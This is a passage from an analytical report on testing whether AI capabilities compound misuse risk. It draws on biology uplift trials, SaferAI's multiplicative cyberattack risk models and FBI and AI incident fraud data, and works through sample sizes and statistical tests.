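Results in the laboratory have been much less clear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest trial of its kind. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on practical tasks that stood in for more dangerous work. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% margin on that difference is about ±7.5 percentage points, so AI may have modestly raised or lowered the completion rate. The AI group did get further on average, with more people than the other group completing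 each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

A very small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested the opposite. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time.

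The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same contrast between large gains on digital tasks and small gains in laboratory work. It adds that people with some university-level training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that recruit only novices may underestimate how much an agent helps.

None of these trials varied access to a design tool, so each estimates R10 − R00 at best. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not apply once developers build more tools on top of the models.

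### Laboratory skill as the bottleneck

Sceptics about AI and biological risk argue that the hard part has always been laboratory work, rather than information or design. This work depends on manual skill and unwritten judgement, often called tacit knowledge, and a better design doesn't help someone who can't carry it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who don't dismiss the risk, also regard a lack of skill, rather than of knowledge, as the usual barrier for an untrained person.

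The implication for a joint effect depends on whether the agent can supply the skill. Suppose first that it can't, and that only one person in three can do the practical work, with or without the agent or the tool. All four risks are then a third of what they would otherwise be, and so is the superadditivity contrast. The contrast keeps its sign, so compounding is still present but harder to detect. If nobody can do the practical work, all four risks are zero and the test is uninformative.

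If an agent can coach people through the practical work, a novice needs both the design tool to supply a design and the agent to help make it. The skill barrier is what makes both factors necessary. Sandbrink's argument depends on something like this, but he leaves open whether written or spoken instructions can replace enough of the practice.

A later analysis weakens the laboratory trial's apparent evidence that they can't. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a planning step that participants did entirely on a computer. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as having got it right. According to the notebooks, only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and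 12 of those 29 succeeded. Their success rate was therefore 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 plans are counted as sound.

Many of the bad plans followed wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 29 participants may have been more skilled than the others, so the 41% might not hold for everyone. Still, some failures that seemed to come from a lack of skill came from bad information, which newer models or specialised software could plausibly correct.

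In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists, again including Mak, argue that critics treat two kinds of skill as one: basic techniques, which novices can pick up within weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. The argument rests mainly on their own laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues' results fit it only in part. More than half of the group without AI mastered one hands-on task that people usually learn from a mentor and that the investigators had expected to be hard. But only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence in eight weeks, and wrong advice from AI can't explain the failures of people who had no AI.

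### A trial with four arms

A direct test would assign people at random to four groups: internet only, internet and an agent, internet and a design tool, or all three. Everyone would attempt the same harmless task, such as improving an enzyme for washing powder. An independent laboratory that didn't know who was in which group would measure the results.

The enzyme specification should be demanding enough that people rarely meet it without a design tool. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, and their own turned out to be too easy. A test for a joint effect also needs a demanding specification because Sandbrink's claim applies to difficult targets. But success must be possible in every group, so the outcome can't be "used the tool correctly", since some groups won't have the tool.

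The investigators would also need to define the outcome in advance, including the deadline and the exact threshold. Hong and colleagues lowered one of their thresholds after the trial had ended, though before they knew who was in which group. They sensibly counted as failures the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which keeps the groups as they were randomly assigned.

Keeping the two factors apart would be harder. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents can rebuild selected functions of some published biological tools, but did not clearly show this for the most complex tool tested. An agent may therefore supply factor B itself. If this happens in the agent-only group, R10 moves towards R11 and the contrast shrinks, even though the combination is no less powerful. Investigators could forbid agents from rebuilding tools, which would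 isolate the tool's contribution, or allow it, which would be closer to what a real user could do. The protocol should state which option the trial uses, because they answer different questions.

Participants may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' control group admitted to using it occasionally. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such use as a threat to these trials, along with model updates partway through. Hong and colleagues' participants received two new models during the study. A change of model matters more in a trial that tests both an agent and a biological design tool, because a new agent may work better with the tool than the old one did.

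The choice of test depends on whether monotonicity holds, meaning that neither capability ever causes someone to fail who would have succeeded without it. These trials give reason to doubt that assumption, because some participants followed bad advice from a model, and a few of them might otherwise have found a sound method online. The excess-risk test doesn't need the assumption, but it is much more expensive.

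### How many people it would take

Suppose the true success rates are 5% with neither factor, 10% with the agent only, 10% with the tool only and 25% with both. These figures are invented. The noisy-OR prediction from the first three risks is 14.7%, so 25% would be substantial compounding. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [sum of R(1 − R) over the arms used] / (contrast)²

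The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect (its power). For superadditivity, the sum is 0.415 and the contrast is 0.10, so n is about 257. The excess-risk test uses three arms, and its sum is slightly smaller, at 0.3675, but its contrast is only 0.05. Halving the contrast quadruples the number of people needed, other things being equal, and n comes to about 909.

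| Comparison (invented risks) | Contrast | People per arm | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors against the tool only | 0.15 | 77 | 154 |
| Superadditivity, four arms | 0.10 | 257 | 1,028 |
| Excess risk, three arms | 0.05 | 909 | 2,727 |

The first row covers the easy question, whether an agent helps someone who already has the tool. Hong and colleagues' trial was almost exactly the right size to answer it. If they had split their 153 participants into four arms of about 38, the superadditivity test would have had roughly a 25% chance of detecting this effect, and the excess-risk test about 13%. Zhang and colleagues had 57 participants in all, and the Los Alamos pilot had ten.

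Detecting very large effects takes far fewer observations. A few dozen attempts per cell would reveal a jump like the one from 3% to 43% in Jones and colleagues' coding benchmark.

Planned sample sizes can also be too small if they assume completion rates that are too high. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. The control group completed it at about a third of the assumed rate. If all four invented risks were a third as high, testing for superadditivity would take about 875 people per arm, and testing for excess risk about 3,135. A practical barrier that stops two people in three would raise the required numbers by the same amount.

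Unauthorised AI use increases the number of participants needed, especially for the excess-risk test. If one in ten people in the two groups without an agent used one anyway, and benefited as much as those assigned one, the superadditivity test would need about 330 people per arm and the excess-risk test more than 1,900. The *Principles and Guidelines* also call for a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. With the original risks, a two-sided test at that level would raise the numbers to about 553 and 1,957 per arm, respectively.

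Romero-Severson and colleagues would probably consider this approach a mistake, because they think people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies. They would rather collect detailed observations of where people get stuck. That is reasonable advice for a pilot, and such observations could show that the agent helped at one step and the tool at another. But they can't show what the same person would have done with only one of them, and testing for compounding requires that comparison.

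The participant time needed depends mostly on the kind of task. Hong and colleagues scheduled 156 hours of laboratory time per participant, which would total about 160,000 hours for 1,028 people. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 13 hours for any task, which would total about 13,400 hours for the same number of people. A four-arm trial on a computer therefore looks feasible. Having each person attempt different tasks under all four conditions, as Zhang and colleagues' smaller group did with two, could reduce the number of participants needed. However, participants might use what they learned from the agent in tasks they are meant to do without one.

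### From a harmless task to real harm

A computer-based trial would be cheaper, but existing trials suggest its result might not carry over to the laboratory. In studies that used AI models of roughly the same generation, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on computer-based tasks, but no more likely to complete the laboratory work. Even the laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a workplace, and it simplified some of the tasks.

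If the remaining obstacles stop the same share of people in all four groups, the contrast gets smaller but stays positive, as with the practical barrier. But the shares may differ, because someone who reached a design with an agent's help may understand it less well than someone who worked alone, and so may fail more often later. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of successful agent users get through the remaining obstacles and 60% of the others do. The four risks of 5%, 10%, 10% and 25% become 3%, 3%, 6% and 7.5%. The superadditivity contrast falls from 10 points to 1.5, and the excess-risk contrast falls from +5 points to −1.5.

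The real contrast could instead be larger than the one in the trial, if the agent also helps with the later obstacles. A trial that uses a harmless task can't determine whether the real contrast is larger or smaller unless the task includes the later stages, and some of those have no harmless equivalent.

Safeguards complicate the definition of factor A. Hong and colleagues gave participants models with the safety filters switched off, whereas several commercial models refused much of what Lee and colleagues asked and everything in Cai and colleagues' benchmark. Requests about a washing-powder enzyme would trigger few refusals, so the trial would estimate what an agent and a tool can do together when the agent complies. A developer would need separate evidence on how often the agent complies with someone who means harm.

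## Cyberattack risk models that multiply AI's effects

Without a four-group trial, analysts can still model an attack and calculate what AI would add to it. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine such models of cyberattacks. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm, so these nine are a large addition. Because SaferAI's models multiply AI's effects on different parts of an attack, they predict compounding for almost any inputs.

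### Four factors and a chain of steps

Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and method. In the simplest, an amateur gets into a company's email and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice. In the most advanced, a state agency steals weapons designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself. The expected yearly harm is a product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

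One model covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt files and demand payment. For the case without useful AI, SaferAI assumes 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million of damage a year.

Cyber risk models commonly multiply their factors. Anthropic gives the traditional equation as threat × vulnerability × impact, although its own score for malicious users combines three signals into a number from 0 to 100.

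The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances that its steps succeed. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and keeps only those whose failure would end the attack. For a ransomware group, these include getting in, running its code, gaining higher privileges, spreading through the network, stealing files and encrypting them. SaferAI puts the baseline chance of spreading at 65% and of encrypting at 80%, assuming that the previous step worked. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the probabilities of required steps and uses an OR gate for routes that an attacker can try independently. The OR gate is the noisy-OR formula with the background risk set to zero.

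To estimate AI's effect, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty, then discussed their answers and revised them. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

The human experts covered only the small-firm ransomware model, and their work took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight models, SaferAI simulated five experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as people with different backgrounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using simulated experts in general, which are cheap and fast enough to supply thousands of estimates.

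SaferAI arranges the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. A computer then draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times with different draws and experts. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, gives a range of possible harm instead of a single figure. Jackson and colleagues (2026) also use a Bayesian network in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

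### The estimates

SaferAI considers two levels of AI: the best systems of late 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and a hypothetical AI that has mastered both. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' answers gave these most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets:

| | Late-2025 AI | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
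| Attempts per attacker per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15.1%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 17.6%) |
| Yearly harm | $103m ($9m to $1.7bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

The distributions are so skewed that multiplying the factors' most likely values doesn't give the most likely total. For the same reason, the 1.6% isn't comparable with the 6.4% baseline, which comes from multiplying single best guesses.

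The human experts expected much larger increases in harm for this scenario than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates magnifies such differences, so an estimator who is 70% lower on attackers, attempts and damage ends up with a total 37 times lower.

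Of the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI raised the estimated harm most in the amateur invoice fraud scenario. It lowered the estimate in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. SaferAI says the decreases are partly because simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even if the best guess doesn't change.

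SaferAI also uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the change in harm among the four factors. The method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. The largest contributor varied across the nine scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts.

The division uses logarithms, which turn products into sums, so no part of the increase is assigned to the factors jointly. If AI doubled all four factors, harm would rise sixteenfold and each factor would get 25% of the credit. In dollars, harm would increase by 15 times the baseline. Each doubling alone would add one times the baseline, or four in total, and the other 11 would arise only because the doublings happen together.

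### Required steps and alternative routes

SaferAI's models describe one AI system with several effects, but the same arithmetic applies to two capabilities. Let factor A raise the chance of passing one required step from a to a′, and let factor B raise the chance of passing another from b to b′. The four risks are ab, a′b, ab′ and a′b′, so:

R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 = (a′ − a)(b′ − b)

This is positive whenever both capabilities help. The result is different if the two steps are alternative routes. In each row of this table, A and B each raise one chance from 0.1 to 0.3 (invented figures):

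| Structure of the attack | R00 | R10 | R01 | R11 | Superadditivity contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps required | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| Either route works, attacker tries both | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Attacker picks one route at random | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |

The capabilities do exactly the same thing in all three rows. Only the modeller's diagram differs, and it decides whether they compound.

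In the first row, leaky noisy-OR predicts a combined risk of about 0.05, but the actual figure is 0.09. The two steps are independent in the ordinary sense, since getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the other. But A and B are not independent causes, because some attacks would fail at the first step without A and at the second without B, so they need both. VanderWeele and Richardson's example of two gene variants, each acting on its own protein, has the same structure.

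The excess-risk test detects this structure only when the improvements are large. For two required steps, it passes if:

(a′/a − 1)(b′/b − 1) > 1

If both steps improve by the same proportion, each step's probability of success has to more than double for the excess-risk result to be positive. If each rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the risk is 0.01 with neither step improved, 0.012 with either one improved, and 0.0144 with both improved. The superadditivity contrast is still positive, at 0.0004, but the excess-risk result is −0.0096. An experiment would need about 1.8 million attempts per cell to detect a contrast that small, by the sample-size formula used for the biology trial. For a rise from 0.1 to 0.3, it would need about 580 per cell.

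Many steps in the ransomware model already have success probabilities too high to double. Even a perfect AI could raise the chance of spreading through the network by only 54% and the chance of encrypting files by only 25%. The left-hand side of the condition is then about 0.13, so the excess-risk test could never detect the model's compounding between those two steps.

Other routes to success also make the excess-risk test harder to pass. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they left some routes out for simplicity. In the first row of the table, the excess-risk result is 0.03. An overlooked independent route that worked 3% of the time in every group would make that result slightly negative.

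The formula also gives a positive contrast when both capabilities hinder the attacker, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. This is plausible, since late-2025 AI lowered all four of SaferAI's factors in the espionage scenario. If each capability lowers the success probability of one required step from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk is 0.09 with neither capability, 0.03 with either one alone and 0.01 with both. The contrast is again +0.04, because the two hindrances together prevent less than the sum of what each prevents alone. The excess-risk result is −0.05, so that test correctly shows no compounding.

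### Repeated attempts

AI may let an attacker try more often as well as succeed more often. Let A double the number of attempts and B double the chance that each one succeeds. SaferAI's formula counts expected successes, which quadruple. But an investigator may record only whether the attacker succeeded at all, and then the result depends on the starting point. These figures are invented, and each attempt is independent of the others:

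| Starting point and outcome | R00 | R10 | R01 | R11 | Superadditivity contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts at 1%: any success | 0.096 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.332 | +0.063 |
| 100 attempts at 1%: any success | 0.634 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.982 | −0.117 |
| 10 attempts at 1%: expected successes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 100 attempts at 1%: expected successes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | +1 |

(The last two rows contain average counts, not risks.)

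The second contrast is negative because risk can't exceed 100%, and passing the test would require a combined risk above 110%. Noisy-OR predicts a combined risk of 0.261 in the first row and 0.951 in the second, and the combined risk is higher than that in both. At a 1% success rate per attempt, the contrast changes sign at about 48 attempts, when the attacker already has a 38% chance of succeeding without either capability.

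If the investigator who starts from 100 attempts counts only attackers with at least three successes, the contrast changes again, to about +0.20.

This matters for SaferAI's models because Murray and colleagues say that in their last step they estimate both the yearly chance of at least one successful incident and its expected impact. In the ransomware model, a group that makes 200 attempts, each with a 6.4% chance of success, is practically certain to succeed at least once. All four risks would be close to 1 and the contrast close to zero, while the expected damage could still quadruple. The yearly number of successes or the money lost is therefore a more useful outcome for a common crime, while the chance of any success makes more sense for a rare event such as a regional power cut.

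### How much the models show

If A helps with one required step, B helps with another and nothing else changes, it follows mathematically that the two compound. The models don't test whether real attacks work this way.

SaferAI didn't ask its experts about combinations of benchmark scores either. It ties each factor to a single benchmark. In the ransomware model, getting in depends on the AI's BountyBench score, and spreading through the network depends on its Cybench score. SaferAI plots total harm against both scores, and the corners of that plot resemble the four cells, but the corner for an AI that is good at both comes from multiplying answers about one benchmark at a time. SaferAI chose this method because asking about every combination of scores would greatly increase the number of questions.

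The ranges in the results don't reflect this doubt, because every draw uses the same multiplication. This is true even for late-2025 AI, where the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

An attack can require two steps without the effects of improving each one compounding. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of firms are weak and half are strong. Without AI, attackers pass each step 20% of the time at weak firms and never at strong ones. Factor A affects only the first step at strong firms, letting attackers pass it at 40% of them. Factor B affects only the second step at weak firms, raising the success rate there to 60%.

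| | R00 | R10 | R01 | R11 | Superadditivity contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying average success rates | 2% | 6% | 6% | 18% | +8 points |
| What happens at the firms | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% | 0 |

The average success rate triples at both steps, but the extra firms that A lets attackers into are all ones where the attack then fails. SaferAI reduces this problem by defining each scenario narrowly and asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. This would solve the problem only if the experts reconsidered the second step for attackers who had got past the first with A's help.

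The four main factors may also affect each other. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but they leave this effect out. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work, a critic addressed as Fabien expects attacks to become much more common when they are very profitable, and defenders to spend more when their losses grow.

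These effects push the contrast in opposite directions. Suppose doubling attempts and doubling success rates gave harms of 1, 2, 2 and 4 in the four cells, a contrast of 1. If the higher success rate also attracted 50% more attackers, the harms would be 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the contrast would be 2. If defenders instead reacted strongly enough to limit harm to three times the baseline, the contrast would be zero. In its replies, SaferAI agrees that assuming fixed defences and independent factors is a serious limitation. It adds that modelling the dependencies would require further estimates, which the experts might get wrong.

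#### The case for writing it down

SaferAI defends its approach by arguing that people can criticise an explicit model piece by piece. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares the nine models to WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975. Critics attacked that study fiercely, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had traced much of the risk to seemingly minor events rather than the catastrophic failures that regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such an event that same year.

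Murray and colleagues also tested whether reviewers notice mistakes. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and errors in the numbers, and nobody has tested whether a reviewer would notice the wrong gate.

Fabien doubts that expert agreement on narrow questions is worth much. If experts agree on each one but disagree about the total damage, he argues, they must disagree about the model, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model themselves. He would ask experts directly about total damage, so that they can account for profit, defence and anything else they think matters. SaferAI replies that experts answering such a broad question may each imagine a different attack. It hopes to collect both kinds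 of estimate and use the broad ones to find unrealistic parts of the detailed model.

Comparing the two would be useful here, since experts could estimate the harm from each capability alone and from both together without multiplying anything, though their estimates would still be opinions. SaferAI seems right on the narrower point, since readers can raise the objection about weak and strong firms only because the multiplication is explicit.

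### Evidence that could contradict them

Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicted ten times the baseline damage and yearly loss figures showed no effect, its estimates and variables would need review. However, the total wouldn't show which part of the model was wrong, since there might have been fewer attackers than expected, or better defences. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment*, write that AI strengthens both attack and defence, at costs that may favour the attackers. A correct total wouldn't confirm the model's structure either, because a fourfold rise can come from two factors that each doubled or from one that quadrupled.

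AI's cyber capabilities are also improving. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. Researchers therefore can't use losses from 2026 to test a prediction for late-2025 AI unless they know which systems the attackers used.

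A trial could test the structure directly. Researchers could set AI agents to attack practice networks, with a tool for getting in, a tool for spreading, both or neither. If the two steps are required and each tool affects only its own step by a fixed proportion, the combined risk should be:

R11 = R10 × R01 / R00

The researchers should also record where each attempt stopped. In the weak-and-strong example, A would raise the share of attackers who get in from 10% to 30%, but the share of those who then pass the second step would fall from 20% to about 7%. The researchers could tell from the totals that the multiplication had failed, but they would need the step records to see why. The trial would need many different networks, since hundreds of runs against one network mostly measure that network's weaknesses.

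Security companies hold data that could support a weaker test. Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure* (2026) sorts organisations by how heavily they are attacked and how exposed their systems are, and counts the months in which each showed signs of later-stage attack activity. Organisations high on both had up to 3.3 times as many such months as those low on both. Higher exposure should raise the count by the same percentage at every level of attack if the two factors multiply, and by the same number of months if they add. Neither factor is an AI capability, but investigators could sort organisations the same way by the AI tools used against them, if they could identify those tools.

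SaferAI has not yet checked its models against incident data, and calls this an essential next step. The most useful records would include failed attempts and the step at which each one stopped. Attackers publish little about their work, and what they do publish is mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they detect.

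## Fraud complaints and AI incident databases

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of about $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first with a section on AI. It lists 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) as AI-related, with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

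These figures, unlike the experiments and the risk models, describe criminals who took real money. But an investigator can apply the two tests to the figures only if the complaints show which AI tools each criminal used.

### How a complaint becomes AI-related

IC3 uses the descriptor "AI Related" for tracking and can add it only after someone has chosen a crime type. It applies if the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such details. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, the FBI has cautioned that the AI count depends on keywords.

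The label therefore depends on what the victim wrote. If a clerk makes a payment because of a cloned voice and never suspects the voice was fake, the complaint won't mention AI and IC3 won't count it. Someone who bought worthless shares in an invented AI company may well mention AI, and IC3 could count that complaint even if the fraudster used no AI.

Missed cases are probably the bigger problem. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, is the category closest to the invoice fraud in the earlier examples. Only 135 of its 24,768 complaints, about one in 180, are AI-related. For investment fraud the share is about one in 17, and the FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI warned in a July 2026 notice that AI-generated content is often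 difficult to identify. The notice's list of what victims should put in a complaint includes details such as account numbers and how the criminal made contact, but not whether AI was used.

Some victims may also be more likely to mention AI than others. People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints in 2025 but only 14% of the AI-related ones. Criminals may have used AI on older people less often, or older people may have recognised it less often. The average loss in AI-related business email complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of that type. AI may help criminals steal more, but a company that loses more also has more reason to find out how it happened.

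The tables in the AI section divide complaints by crime type and don't separate voice cloning from generated text. The listed types account for only 13,496 of the complaints. Many of the others may belong under "No Lead Value", an extra row in an FBI table for a single state. The closest figure for voice cloning is a loss of over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. That is the total for a type of scam, so it doesn't show how many of the criminals also used AI to write messages.

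These figures cannot fill any of the four cells. The AI-related complaints mix cases of A only, B only and both with deepfake videos and mistaken references to AI. The remaining complaints mix frauds that didn't use AI with frauds where nobody noticed the AI. The number of attempts is also missing, because someone who threw away a false invoice has little reason to complain.

### Databases built from news stories

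*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two public databases that collect AI incidents from around the world. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles for human editors to check. It held 1,460 incidents at the time of the study. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

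The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of harms. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can be counted as a second incident. The AI Incident Database sometimes puts many harms under one title. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search it for deepfake investment scams in 2025, they found 21 matching incidents. Their estimate of the number of victims in those incidents ranged from 23 to 970,166.

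Both databases include an event only if AI was involved, so neither has any cases for the cell without AI. An investigator who reads the articles to sort the incidents into A only, B only and both often won't be able to tell which tools the criminal used. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that those with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes. The database's editors invite companies to add their own accounts, but only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response.

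The OECD's hazards, in which no harm has occurred yet, are in the database because journalists chose to write about them, and they include general articles about possible dangers. They aren't a sample of failed attempts, so they aren't a suitable comparison group.

Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics from the AI Incident Database, and instead use the database to study how companies and the public respond to incidents. It seems better suited to that than to estimating risks.

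### From harm to record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a harm must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that AI played a part. A record of the harm must exist and reach someone who reports it. The database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

The effects of the filters multiply, so a small advantage at each one can produce a large difference overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are six filters, and that a fraud using one AI tool has a 50% chance of passing each filter while a fraud using two has a 60% chance. About 1.6% of the one-tool frauds and 4.7% of the two-tool frauds would reach the database, a threefold difference. Two-tool frauds may well have such an advantage, because Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour events that are dramatic,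 novel and unmistakably about AI. A fraud that backs up a director's cloned voice with forged letters is more dramatic than one that uses only a well-written email.

A raw count also depends on how readily people report incidents, how much exposure there is, and how often harm occurs per exposure. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur and estimate it separately. For self-driving cars in the United States, reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

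They use a direct measurement of exposure where one exists. If not, they combine partial sources, and if that fails, they ask experts for a range. If the range covers more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, they give no estimate. For voice-clone fraud, they suggest combining census data with surveys of how many people scammers have contacted.

Exposure is much harder to measure for deliberate harm, because attackers don't announce their activity and failed attacks go unreported. For deepfake investment scams, the right measure of exposure is the number of approaches scammers made, which nobody knows. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate the number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, but that number has barely changed since 2023 and doesn't show how many of them scammers approached. They thought it more likely than not that exposure was growing faster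 than harm, but labelled the trend unclassifiable.

The two tests need an exposure figure for each cell, because the same fraud counts can give different results depending on the number of attempts. In an invented example, a register contains 200 frauds with A only, 200 with B only and 600 with both, and criminals made a million attempts with each tool alone. If they also made a million attempts with both, the risks are 20, 20 and 60 per 100,000, and the excess-risk test passes. If they made two million attempts with both, R11 is 30 per 100,000 and the test fails.

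Rough estimates of exposure may be too imprecise for this test. Mengesha and colleagues attach an uncertainty factor to each estimate. A factor of 1.5 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between two thirds of the estimate and one and a half times it. If the six estimates behind those risks of 20, 20 and 60 each had a factor of 1.5, there would still be about a one in seven chance that the true R11 was no higher than R10 + R01.

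New laws are unlikely to supply the missing data. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk, but it doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of leading developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents. These laws probably wouldn't require anyone to report a thief who redirects one invoice with a chatbot and a cloned voice.

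### Selective reporting

Incomplete reporting shrinks both contrasts but preserves their signs, as long as victims report the same share of frauds in every cell. Differences in reporting between cells can change the signs.

In this invented example, the true risks are exactly additive. Victims report 30% of frauds that used both tools and 10% of frauds in the other three cells.

| Frauds per 100,000 attempts (invented) | R00 | R10 | R01 | R11 | Superadditivity contrast | Excess-risk contrast |
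|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| Recorded | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | +6 | +5 |

The records pass both tests even though there is no excess. A reporting difference smaller than threefold can also produce this result. With these risks, the superadditivity test gives a false positive whenever victims report combined frauds at a higher rate than other frauds, and the excess-risk test gives one when the rate is more than a third higher.

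Selective reporting can also hide compounding. Suppose R11 is really 60, so the true risks pass both tests. If frauds that combine a cloned voice with a good letter are so convincing that victims report only 5% of them, the recorded risks are 1, 2, 2 and 3, which are exactly additive.

Investigators can still use the excess-risk test if they can bound the differences in reporting rates. If the reporting rate for combined frauds is at most k times the rate in either single-tool cell, the recorded R11 must exceed k × (R10 + R01) to show excess risk. In the example, 9 is 2.25 times the sum of 2 and 2, so the result would pass the test with k = 2 but not with k = 3, the reporting difference that produced it.

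Large differences in reporting rates are plausible because so few people report fraud. Mengesha and colleagues cite US Federal Trade Commission research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local consumer organisation. A rise from 5% to only 15% would triple the reporting rate. A survey could estimate these rates by asking a random sample of people whether they had lost money to fraud and whether they had reported it, but it would need many victims to estimate each cell's rate separately.

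### Tools that victims don't notice

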